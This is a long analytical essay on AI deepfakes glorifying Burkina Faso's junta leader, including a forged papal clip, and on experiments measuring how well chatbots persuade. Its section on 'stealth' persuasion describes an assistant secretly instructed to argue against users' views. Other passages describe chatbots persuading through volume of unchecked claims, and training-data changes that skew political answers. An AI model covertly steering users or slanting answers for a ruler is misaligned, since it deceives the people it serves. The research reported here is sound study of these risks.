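Hundreds of AI-made videos about Traoré appeared from late April 2025, according to the BBC's *Deepfakes, celebrities, and fake news used to glorify the junta leader* (2025). Earlier that month, General Michael Langley, the head of US Africa Command, had told the US Senate that the junta was using the country's gold to protect itself. Many of Traoré's admirers took this to mean Washington wanted to remove him.

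One fake video shows Beyoncé in combat gear, climbing onto an armoured vehicle while a song asks God to protect Traoré. Another shows R. Kelly at a piano, praying for "a soldier in a holy fight". Kelly is serving a 30-year prison sentence for crimes including the sex trafficking of minors. One song imitating his voice had more than two million views by July, according to AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta chief* (2025). New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* found channels that used the same lyrics for several stars.

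Forgers have also faked speeches by Traoré himself. More than 26 million people watched or shared a speech he never gave about Africa's minerals. The British fact-checkers Full Fact matched the image in another speech, 25 minutes long, to a photograph of him at a 2023 summit in St Petersburg, where his uniform had the same creases (*Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake*, 2025). The voice in that speech gives his age as 34, though he was already 37.

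Listeners would learn very little about Burkina Faso from a real song by Beyoncé, since she has no special knowledge of the country, but the song could still make Traoré look glamorous and admired abroad. Many people would take a pope's praise more seriously, because they expect popes to judge how rulers behave.

### The papal clip

The cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025. On 12 May he gave a speech in Italian calling for the defence of press freedom. Five days later somebody posted a 36-minute video on YouTube that combined footage of this speech with a new soundtrack in English. In it the pope appears to address Traoré as "son of the African soil, defender of his people" and to talk about colonialism and the Church.

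A note low down in the YouTube description called the video "a work of fiction inspired by the life of Ibrahim Traoré". A Facebook page called Ghanaba News shared the video without the note, under a caption saying that the pope "speaks truth" and backs Traoré.

Full Fact's *Clip of Pope Leo XIV addressing Burkina Faso leader is fake* (2025) traced the footage to a real speech by comparing the moments when the pope shuffles his papers and looks up. The Vatican's transcript of that speech does not mention Africa. Dominic Lees, an expert on generative AI at the University of Reading, noticed that the voice had no room echo and that the clip had added music, which forgers often use to hide a poor voice clone. The voice also pronounces Traoré's name in two different ways in successive sentences. Full Fact thought the voice was very likely AI-generated but could not rule out a voice actor.

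AFP's *AI-generated Pope sermons flood video-sharing platforms* reports that Vatican News, the Vatican's news service, publicly called the clip a fake. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights deepfakes, told AFP that people did not yet know the new pope's "stance and style". This helped the forger, since people who had followed a pope for years might have found it odd that he spent half an hour flattering a military ruler.

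### Who makes the videos

Some of the makers are fans who earn money from the videos. Oguji Nnamdi Kenneth, a 33-year-old Nigerian, told the BBC that he made one of the R. Kelly videos because he admired Traoré, and that YouTube paid him $2,000 for it. He said he did not want to deceive anyone. Other accounts sell courses on how to profit from viral AI videos.

The junta also has an organised propaganda group, the BIR-C (French initials for "rapid communication intervention battalions"), which claims to be a spontaneous movement of citizens. In a July 2026 investigation, Reporters Without Borders called it a digital militia in which the authorities and their supporters are directly involved. According to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso* (2026), the investigators say that Traoré created the group when he took power and that its members include a serving minister. PlaneteAfrique's *Désinformation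 au Burkina : Abidjan cité dans une enquête de RSF* (2026), by an Ivorian writer, adds that the investigators obtained leaked messages from a WhatsApp group in which, they say, the defence minister asked members to spread a false story linking his Ivorian counterpart to terrorists.

RFI's *Burkina Faso* reports that on 3 August the communication minister, Pingdwendé Gilbert Ouédraogo, said the government was proud of BIR-C's work and told the group that "the government salutes you".

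This is good evidence that the junta supports and partly directs online propaganda, but it does not show that the junta ordered the Beyoncé song or the papal clip. Olaigbe (2026), in *The cyber-fueled cult of Ibrahim Traoré*, writes that Traoré himself has used deepfakes to hide his record, a claim that goes further than the public evidence. In June 2024 Traoré thanked the people who made videos of him speaking Spanish or Chinese, but called the practice "very dangerous". Conspiracy Watch thinks his concern was feigned.

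Russia's part is also uncertain. The research group Code for Africa found 165 Facebook accounts posting identical messages which claimed that Vladimir Putin had sent special forces to protect Traoré from the Americans. The messages had 10.9 million views in ten days. Their identical wording suggests coordination but does not show who was behind it. A Burkinabè communications specialist told AFP that BIR-C had no direct links to Russia, and that Russia only amplified a message that suited it. Even ADF Magazine, a US Africa Command publication with reason to blame Moscow, concedes that it is unclear who made the Beyoncé video.

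### Who watches, and whether it matters

Much of the audience is abroad. The songs are in English, while Burkinabè mostly use French and local languages. An American researcher told AFP that the campaigns were aimed at the country's English-speaking neighbours. The videos have also reached Papua New Guinea, where a Facebook account held up Traoré as a model for new leadership when the prime minister faced a vote of no confidence in April 2025. People shared its video more than 8,000 times, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

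Less is known about viewers in Burkina Faso. Dubawa's *Inside the AI-driven propaganda elevating Burkina Faso’s leader, Ibrahim Traore* found AI-made posters of Traoré in Facebook groups there. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Burkina Faso* argues that the country is especially vulnerable because only 34.9% of people could read in 2022 and almost no independent media are left. This is plausible, but the institute does not show how many Burkinabè saw or believed the videos.

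Nobody seems to have measured whether the videos change opinion. View counts don't show this, because they include people who already admire Traoré, people who are laughing at him and repeat views. Some viewers don't mind if the videos are fake. "If this is AI, then let AI lead us," one wrote under the speech on minerals. John Mutuma, a law student in Nairobi, told New Lines Magazine that he shares such videos, even if they are not real, because they "speak to a truth I feel inside", so he is hardly relying on anyone's endorsement.

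Traoré was also popular before the songs appeared. At the inauguration of Ghana's president in January 2025, with 21 heads of state present, a Nigerian journalist in the audience thought Traoré probably received the loudest ovation of the day. Dubawa credits propaganda for his reception, and some fakes were already circulating, but the largest surge came more than three months later. His popularity may have helped the videos spread as much as they added to it.

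Foreign admirers could make it awkward for neighbouring governments to put pressure on Traoré, but they can do little about his own soldiers, who are the greater danger. AFP reported in July 2025 that the authorities had arrested several officers accused of planning a coup. A forged song in Beyoncé's voice seems unlikely to make such officers more loyal.

### Pressure on real journalists and clergy

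The junta still worries about what real people say. On 24 June 2024 armed men took Atiana Serge Oulon, director of the newspaper L'Événement, from his home in the capital, Ouagadougou. He had earlier accused an army captain of embezzlement. The government later said it had conscripted him, according to Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso Prominent Journalist Forcibly Disappeared 2 Years On* (2026). ABC News' *Burkina Faso junta secretly detained journalist and others, advocacy group says* reports that Reporters Without Borders contradicted this in May 2026. Former detainees had told the group's investigators that guards held Oulon and up to 40 others in a house in Ouagadougou in late 2025 and beat them with ropes and branches.

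In August 2026 more than 40 journalists spent several days in military training in "patriotism", which the authorities presented as a new obligation, according to allAfrica. The government has suspended or dissolved more than 1,100 civil society organisations under a 2025 law, according to the rights group Civicus, cited in allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Under Scrutiny Over Rights Crackdown* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports in *Burkina Faso Targets Critics in Exile* (2026) that the courts are pursuing dozens of people, including journalists and activists who had fled the country, over alleged terrorism offences.

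The case of the Sunni preacher Mohamad Ishaq Kindo is the most revealing because he had supported the government. He had often prayed in his sermons for Traoré's administration and its fight against the jihadists, according to *A Turning Point in Burkina Faso?*, a guest essay on the researcher Alex Thurston's newsletter. About 60% of Burkina Faso's population is Muslim. In May 2026 Kindo criticised a draft law on religious freedoms, and on 26 May the authorities arrested him.

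Worshippers gathered at the capital's big Sunni mosque to demand Kindo's release, a rare public challenge to the junta. The regional governor closed the mosque. A security source told Africanews (2026) that the authorities had detained nearly 100 of Kindo's supporters and sent them to a camp for "civic and citizenship training". The main Muslim federations asked for calm and negotiated for his release. Timbuktu Institute's *Traoré controls religious leaders and the media while expanding his alliances* (2026) records that the legislature unanimously passed the law, which includes criminal penalties, on 20 June.

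Kindo had objected to one law but had not denied Traoré's right to rule, so his criticism was not yet a withdrawal of legitimacy. But criticism from a loyal preacher is credible because he takes a risk by voicing it, and his followers also took a risk by protesting. The junta evidently thought that letting Kindo speak and drowning him out with forged endorsements from popes and singers would not be enough.

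### Real names, invented speakers and AI newsreaders

The forger of the papal clip used the established reputation of a real man, who could deny the forgery. An invented speaker has no reputation of his own, so the forger relies on that of his office. In December 2025, for example, a video on Instagram showed an invented bishop on the steps of an American church turning away agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. "You're not welcome here," he told them, while his parishioners cheered.

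No such bishop exists. *Don't fall for video of priest turning away ICE agents* (Briceño, 2025) found that the same user had posted similar speeches by other priests at other churches and sold courses on making money from AI videos. Some commenters praised the bishop's courage, and others took him for José María Garcia-Maldonado, an auxiliary bishop of Chicago whom ICE had stopped from giving communion to detainees the month before. The story was believable because real clergy had spoken out against ICE.

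This forgery flattered opponents of a government's policy, whatever its maker's politics. Traoré's enemies use forgery too. On 1 March 2026 a fake bulletin attributed to Burkina Faso's state broadcaster, RTB, carried a report that Traoré was sending two infantry battalions to Tehran to support Iran. RTB disowned it, but people shared it thousands of times, according to Modern Ghana's *How a disinformation network is destabilising*. Most pages in the network behind it were located in Côte d'Ivoire, but journalists who investigated the pages could not establish who ran them.

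AI newsreaders usually have no name that viewers would recognise, and rely on looking like real news. In March 2025 one falsely announced that Traoré had launched his own line of aircraft, vehicles and smartphones. Another wore a military uniform while praising him. Polish newsreaders also wore uniforms in 1981, but they had been ordered to.

AI newsreaders can also protect honest reporters. In August 2024, after Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in Venezuela's disputed presidential election and his government began arresting journalists, the Colombia-based organisation Connectas launched a news bulletin with two AI presenters, El Pana and La Chama. The stories came from real journalists at about 20 independent outlets, who did not have to show their faces. The script included a statement that the presenters were not real. Viewers could trust the bulletin as the work of journalists without knowing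 their names, just as people could trust the Sudanese Professionals Association while its leadership was secret.

Forgers do not always need AI. *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) reports that fact-checkers identified 35 altered claims in the Philippine elections of May 2025. Of these, 24 were simple edits such as doctored screenshots, and 11 were likely deepfakes, one of which showed an AI avatar of an invented person endorsing the detained preacher Apollo Quiboloy for the senate.

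### What forgeries do to a real bishop's word

In the earlier example, the independent bishop's denunciation raised a citizen's belief in a stolen election from 50% to 89%. Suppose that a forged video of him denouncing the election appears half the time, whether or not the election was stolen. The citizen knows this but cannot tell a forgery from a real denunciation.

Out of 100 stolen elections, he sees a denunciation in 90. The bishop really denounces 80 of them, and a forgery appears in half of the other 20. Out of 100 clean elections, he sees one in 55, because the bishop wrongly denounces 10 and a forgery appears in half of the other 90. Bayes' rule gives his new belief:

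(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 0.45 / 0.725 ≈ 0.62

The bishop is as honest as he was before the forgeries, but a denunciation in his name now raises the citizen's belief by only 12 percentage points instead of 39. If the citizen sees no denunciation, that belief still falls to 18%.

A citizen who has never heard of forgeries will still raise his estimate to 89% whenever he sees such a video, though he will be wrong in 55 cases out of 145. Forgers gain most from people like him. The real bishop loses more as people learn that forgeries are common, even though the forger then gains less.

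A ruler who stole the election can therefore benefit from fake denunciations of himself. Philip Brant, who researches jihadism in West Africa, sees this danger in the forgeries aimed at the Sahel's juntas. He told the investigators of the false RTB bulletin that if such accounts keep inventing massacres of civilians, people will not believe reports of real ones.

### Authentication and its limits

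The obvious remedy is for the institution to say which statements are its own. Suppose the bishop's office denies every forgery, and four in five citizens see and believe the denial. A citizen who sees a denunciation and no denial should then be 81% sure that the election was stolen, so the bishop has recovered most of his influence. If only one in five citizens sees and believes the denial, the figure is 66%, little higher than with no denial.

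The reach of fake papal videos is a serious problem for the Vatican. Its communications department says it receives dozens of reports of fake accounts every day (Heatherington 2026, *Deepfake popes and bishops abound*). One fake sermon by Pope Leo had 32.9 million views on TikTok, while no video on his official Instagram page had more than 6 million when AFP checked in 2025. The sermon fooled viewers even though it was labelled as AI-made. YouTube and TikTok removed many of the accounts that AFP reported to them, but often after thousands of people had watched the videos.

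Steven Umbrello, a technology ethicist whom Heatherington interviewed, recommends that the Church maintain official channels that Catholics know to check, and respond quickly when a fake goes viral. An institution can also add a digital signature to its recordings, which lets software confirm who issued them and detect later changes. Both methods help people who check, but they do little for a viewer like Mutuma, who shares a video because he agrees with it.

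Invented speakers are harder to deal with because there is no real person to deny making the statement. A diocese can say that it has no such bishop, but the video of the ICE agents did not name a diocese.

Authentication also proves only where a statement came from. A bishop under police pressure can issue an authentic statement of support. Chile's lawyers' college itself reported that proceedings in the junta's detention centres were normal. A regime that controls an institution's website can use it to disown a genuine protest. RTB truthfully disowned the Tehran bulletin, but viewers who distrust a state broadcaster had some reason to doubt the denial.

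Older methods of authentication can be quite strong. In 1986 many Filipinos heard the bishops' statement from their own parish priest, who could check the text with his diocese. A forger would have had to fool or recruit priests all over the country. But this method works only if priests are free to read the statement and churches are open, and in Ouagadougou the governor was able to close the mosque.

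## How well AI persuades without a trusted speaker

The forged videos of Beyoncé and the pope relied on a famous person's reputation. A chatbot can instead try to persuade people by argument, without claiming that anyone they respect agrees. If argument were enough, a ruler might not need the support of bishops or broadcasters, whether real or forged. Experiments published up to November 2026 show that chatbots are very good at changing the opinions of people who choose to discuss a subject with them, but have much less effect on people who are using them for something else.

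### Debaters and canvassers

The best evidence for the power of argument comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Their partner, either a person or an AI model, argued for the position, and the researchers did not tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

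The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The AI models moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation, and beat the debaters by 6 points. Debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments, but the AI still beat them by about 4 points. The canvassers, who had typically held some 10,000 conversations in their careers, trailed the AI by 5.9 points.

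The AI wrote 294-word messages in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. For both humans and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were poor at spotting false claims, and the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with their sense that the other party had lied.

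AI's speed advantage would matter less against a body such as a bishops' conference. The Filipino bishops argued for two days over a statement that priests then read aloud, so typing speed didn't limit what they could say. The persuaders in the experiments were also strangers to their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead "may not extend to persuaders their audience already knows and trusts", a description that fits a priest in his own parish.

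In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, typically ten months after their conversation. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

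This fading is a bigger problem for a ruler than for his opponents. Marcos fell 11 days after the bishops released their statement, so an argument that wore off within months could still have helped bring him down. A ruler who depended on a chatbot's arguments would need to keep repeating them for as long as he wanted to stay in office.

### Votes and petitions

Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes three earlier experiments that tried to change how people would vote in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Chatbots moved Canadian and Polish voters about 10 points towards a candidate they opposed. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates.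 If so, people who have lived under the same ruler for decades, as the Sudanese had under Bashir, would also be hard to move.

Changing people's opinions does little for an opposition unless they also act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to act. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked for about seven minutes with an AI model, which either tried to persuade them to sign a real petition or discussed a neutral subject. The petitions covered issues such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and asylum seekers' right to work. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

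Persuasion raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus and clicked a button slightly more often to earn it money, though the increase in clicks depended largely on one petition about child poverty.

The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions the most but did the least to make them sign, raising signatures by 16.2 points. An AI free to combine all the methods raised them by 23.7. Across versions of the chatbot, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far each changed opinions and how many signatures it gained. That is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the second experiment had only eight versions and they differed little in signatures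 gained. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already had.

The Sudanese Professionals Association spent much of its effort in 2018 and 2019 getting sympathisers to act. But signing a petition to protect trees in Britain is safe, and it makes sense whether or not others sign. Seven minutes of encouragement might have far less effect on someone who risks a beating, as Lukashenko's opponents did, and the petition experiments cannot show how much less.

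### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a conversation about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features, including web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups.

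For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to every citizen. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs or taxes. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

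The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or about half a point on a five-point scale. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert argument changed support by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. The open conversation changed it by 21 points.

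One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it bears on many everyday matters, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income.

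The rarity of the arguments explains only part of why the covert conversations had a weaker effect. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it was about 0.07 standard deviations for each of them (0.034 / 0.51), a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but didn't change their minds any more than others did. The arguments were also short. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

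The comparison is somewhat unfair to covert persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect only immediately afterward. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was larger, at 0.14 standard deviations per person reached. But fading probably accounts for only part of the gap. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on immigration in which more than half of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. At that rate, the open conversation would still have had an effect of about 0.2.

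Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to be effective, which would make it easier to regulate and might drive customers away.

A dictator has less to fear from regulators or lost customers. He could block rival chatbots and make civil servants or conscripts spend an hour a week with his own. This would ensure that they heard the arguments, but everyone would know who was behind them. Those who disagreed would have good reason to pretend they had been convinced. The experiments paid participants regardless of what they ended up thinking, so the results give little idea of how people forced to take part would respond.

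### If persuasion becomes cheaper

Finding an audience also costs money. Chen and colleagues estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter a chatbot persuaded, versus $100 with the usual methods. They found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but the advertisements were much easier to show to large numbers of people. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports nearly the same costs from the published version of the study. Persuasion may have become cheaper since, because *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found newer chatbots more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds.

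Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses an economic model to ask what a governing elite would do if it could change public opinion cheaply. In each period the elite prefers one of two policies, and its preference may change between periods. It can carry out its choice only if at least half the public agrees. It can pay to shift opinion, but the cost rises disproportionately with the size of the shift.

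Suppose that carrying out its preferred policy is worth 1 to the elite, and that shifting a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². The policy it wants now has 65% support, and there is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy in the next and final period. If the elite leaves opinion alone now and later changes its mind, it will have to shift 15% of the public, at a cost of 25 × 0.15² = 0.56. If it first reduces support for its current policy to 60%, this costs 25 × 0.05² = 0.06 now, but a later reversal will cost only 25 × 0.10² = 0.25. Since the chance of a reversal is one in two, the initial cost of 0.06 saves about 0.16 on average in the next period.

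The elite therefore gains by making the public more divided. It would leave an 80% majority alone at these prices, because moving so many people costs too much. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the elite would reduce that majority to 70%. Kunievsky shows that over a longer horizon, too, a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and moves it towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

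Two rival elites that take turns in power behave differently, because a divided public is easy for the next government to win over. Each may try to build a majority too large for its rival to overturn, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". At the original price, the rival would pay to move at most 20% of the public, since 25 × 0.2² = 1, so a majority of 70% is safe. At a quarter of that price, the rival would move up to 40%, so a majority must reach 90% to be safe. If persuasion becomes cheap enough, no majority is safe, and in his simulations both elites push opinion towards an even split.

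The model assumes that a ruler needs a majority for his policies, which suits a democracy better than a military regime like Burkina Faso's. An evenly divided public could also be dangerous for a dictator. In the earlier example, a march needs at least 41 people out of 100, so 50 opponents are more than enough. The elite in this model buys opinion directly, and nobody vouches for anyone. Unlike in Guriev and Treisman's model, the public never asks why the elite wants to persuade it. The model can therefore show how a ruler might use cheap persuasion, but not whether it could replace the support of a trusted speaker such as a bishop.

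### A changed opinion and the right to rule

No experiment described here measured whether people thought a ruler had the right to rule. A Polish voter who moves ten points towards one candidate may still accept the other's right to govern if he wins. People in democracies routinely obey governments they voted against. The Filipino bishops, for their part, denied that Marcos had a moral claim to obedience without declaring Aquino the winner. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, calls persuasive falsehoods from chatbots "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance". She may be right, but the election experiments measured support for candidates. To test legitimacy, researchers would ask people whether they would accept the result, pay their taxes or carry out an order.

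Judgments about legitimacy also often depend on facts that most people cannot check. A chatbot can explain better than most priests why falsifying election returns is wrong, but it cannot observe officials doing it. The technicians who walked out of the Philippine count and the Namfrel volunteers in the polling stations supplied evidence that argument could not have replaced. If a chatbot has been instructed to defend the election, its verdict should count for no more than the paid editor's. Many people might still believe it, given how poorly participants in the debate experiments distinguished true claims from false ones.

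Regimes could also influence the facts a chatbot draws on. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a pessimistic view in which political factions invent facts to suit their side or take over the institutions that establish facts. On that view, a ruler would still want a compliant election commission or medical association for his chatbot to cite. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web* describes research in which small changes to a model's training data produced systematically different answers to the same political question. That finding doesn't show whether people believe the answers.

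The participants lived in democracies and could disagree with a chatbot without fear. People under a dictatorship may suspect that the chatbot reports what they type. They may also have learned to distrust anything official, as many Belarusians distrust state television. Fear or distrust could make them harder to persuade than Britons discussing domestic policy, though people with few other sources of information might be easier to persuade.

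Participants in these experiments also heard only one side during the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested the nearest thing to a reply, a general warning shown to some participants before a chatbot tried to change their views. The warning helped protect them, but it contained no arguments for the opposite case. During an uprising, people would probably hear from both sides. If both had equally good chatbots, their arguments might largely cancel out, and people would again have to decide whom to trust. A ruler could try to prevent this by blocking the other side's chatbot. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the company that builds the best model could also decide which side the model will argue for, so a ruler who relied on a foreign model would depend on that company's goodwill.

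Finally, each participant talked to the chatbot alone and did not learn what anyone else had concluded. In the march example, if a chatbot privately raised the number of opponents from 70 to 80, all 80 would still stay home because each would expect the others to. The chatbot could tell them there were 80 of them, but they would have to believe its count and believe that the others did too.

Private persuasion is more useful to the ruler because he only needs people to stay at home. Suppose his chatbot wins over 21 of the 70 opponents. That is 21% of the whole hundred, the same share that the open conversation about basic income shifted. The remaining 49 would still be enough for a march, which needs 41. If the chatbot won over 30, only 40 would be left, too few to march. But if the effect faded as it did in the debate experiments, about 26 of those 30 would be opponents again within ten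 months.

Even a lasting change in private opinion might not keep the ruler's officials loyal. A chatbot could convince a general that the president deserves to stay in power, but if Przeworski is right, the general would still want to abandon the president if he thought the other generals were about to.

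## Whether listeners need a human source

Participants in the debate experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A Catholic who heard the bishops' statement in Manila in 1986 knew who was speaking, and probably trusted the statement partly for that reason. A machine cannot hold a faith, go to prison for it, or be shunned by neighbours for lying. If people trust a speaker because he can do or suffer these things, a chatbot could not replace him when they have to take someone's word, even if it argued better than any priest.

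### Credibility-enhancing displays

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people are more inclined to learn from those whose actions show that they believe what they say. He called these actions credibility-enhancing displays, meaning actions that would demand too much of someone who did not hold the belief. The standard example is a person who says that a blue mushroom is safe and then eats it. Fasting, frequent prayer and priestly celibacy can likewise show belief in a religion.

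A display of this kind is evidence that the speaker is sincere, because an insincere speaker would be less willing to take the risk or make the sacrifice. He may still be wrong, as when someone eats a mushroom to show that it is safe and is poisoned. A bishop's celibacy is good evidence that he believes in God, but it is not evidence of who altered the election returns. To vouch for a fact, he also needs some way of knowing it. For a moral judgment, sincerity may be most of what listeners want, which helps explain the respect that Polish actors won by their boycott.

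Some survey evidence supports Henrich. People who grew up around adults who visibly lived by their religion are more likely to be religious themselves. But *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) points out that children in such homes may also be under more pressure to believe. Robot preachers offered a way around this problem, because a robot can deliver a sermon but cannot believe it or make sacrifices for it.

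### Robot preachers

In 2019 the Kodaiji Temple in Kyoto introduced Mindar, a robot made to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy. Jackson and colleagues surveyed 398 visitors as they left either Mindar's hall or a nearby building where a human priest preached. The visitors rated both preachers on statements such as whether each was a good religious role model. On average they gave the robot 3.12 out of 5 and the human 3.51. The gap is small, and since 3 is the middle of the scale, the visitors were not very enthusiastic about either.

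Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about $8, and could give any part of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the robot, 68% gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard the human. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many gave everything.

The researchers could not choose who heard which preacher. Only 39% of the robot's listeners believed in God, compared with 62% of the priest's. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The robot also gave a different sermon from the priest's, with special effects.

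The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, avoided these problems. Its 239 visitors heard the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*, delivered by a robot on randomly chosen days and by a human on the others. Visitors rated the robot 1.15 points lower than the human on the five-point scale. Those who heard the robot also donated about 27% less, according to the researchers' model, and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. Because the study randomised days instead of visitors and lasted only two weeks, a few unusual days could have distorted the result.

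In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Jackson had written it, but half the readers believed that an AI program had. They rated the AI author's credibility at 4.40 out of 10, compared with 7.55 from the other readers for the supposed human preacher. Readers also rated the AI much lower on having a mind, meaning the ability to think and plan or to feel hunger and thirst. These ratings statistically accounted for its lower credibility.

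The credibility ratings partly reflect whether people think machines can have beliefs. One of the statements was that the preacher believes the message of the sermon, and anyone who thinks machines have no beliefs must disagree, even if they found the sermon inspiring. Listeners' actual or expected responses are better evidence, and here the online gap was narrower. Readers averaged 5.41 out of 10 for the AI and 6.41 for the human when asked how committed they would feel to their faith if they heard the sermon in their own church. They also took part before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had much experience of AI that could write.

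In Kyoto, among visitors who thought highly of human preachers, those who heard the robot made far fewer donations. Hearing it made little difference among other visitors. In Singapore, visitors on robot days also rated the temple itself 0.80 points less credible. A church that let a machine speak for it might therefore lose the most support among the people who trusted it most.

### One cleric in two sets of clothes

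A robot differs from a priest in body and voice as well as in office. An experiment in Kabul isolated the effect of office. Condra, Isaqzadeh and Linardi (2017), in *Clerics and Scriptures*, had a Muslim cleric ask day labourers in person to contribute to a hospital, sometimes in civilian clothes and sometimes in clerical dress. The share who gave was 50% when he wore civilian clothes and 83% when he wore clerical dress.

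The clerical dress did not raise more money, however, because most of the labourers gave the smallest possible amount. The researchers' summary in MPSA's *Clerics and Scriptures* gives this amount as 10 afghanis. In an earlier paper, *Selecting (In) and Crowding Out*, they used simulations to argue that the dress compelled unwilling people to give. For a third group, the cleric wore clerical dress and added verses from the Qur'an. In this group, 82% gave and 30% made large contributions, compared with 17% when he dressed as a civilian, and the average gift doubled.

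Condra and his colleagues conclude that the power to move people spiritually comes from the scripture, not the man. Their experiment does not quite show this, because nobody heard the man recite the verses while he was in civilian clothes. The verses may have worked only because the labourers thought he was entitled to recite them. If the verses would have worked no matter who recited them, a machine could use them too, and the robot Mindar already recites the Heart Sutra.

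Minimal compliance raises little money, but it can be enough in politics, since a reluctant marcher adds as much to the size of a crowd as an eager one. In the earlier example, 70 people opposed the ruler and a march needed at least 41. If half of them answered a call, 35 would come, which is too few. If 83% did, 58 would come, which is enough. Giving a coin to a hospital is much safer than marching, so the Kabul percentages would not apply to marches, but they show how an office can bring out people whom a private citizen could not.

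### Arguments that work whoever makes them

The speaker seems to matter much less when a message consists of reasons and facts. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed Americans an AI-written argument about a policy such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label. The arguments moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

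*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the study had 1,601 participants, 92% of whom believed the label they saw. Older people reacted somewhat more negatively to the AI label. The researchers deliberately chose issues that were not very divisive, so people had little reason to care whose side the author was on.

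A second experiment used a conversation instead of a short text. In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, 955 people talked with an AI model that argued against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held. Their confidence in the belief fell about as much whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

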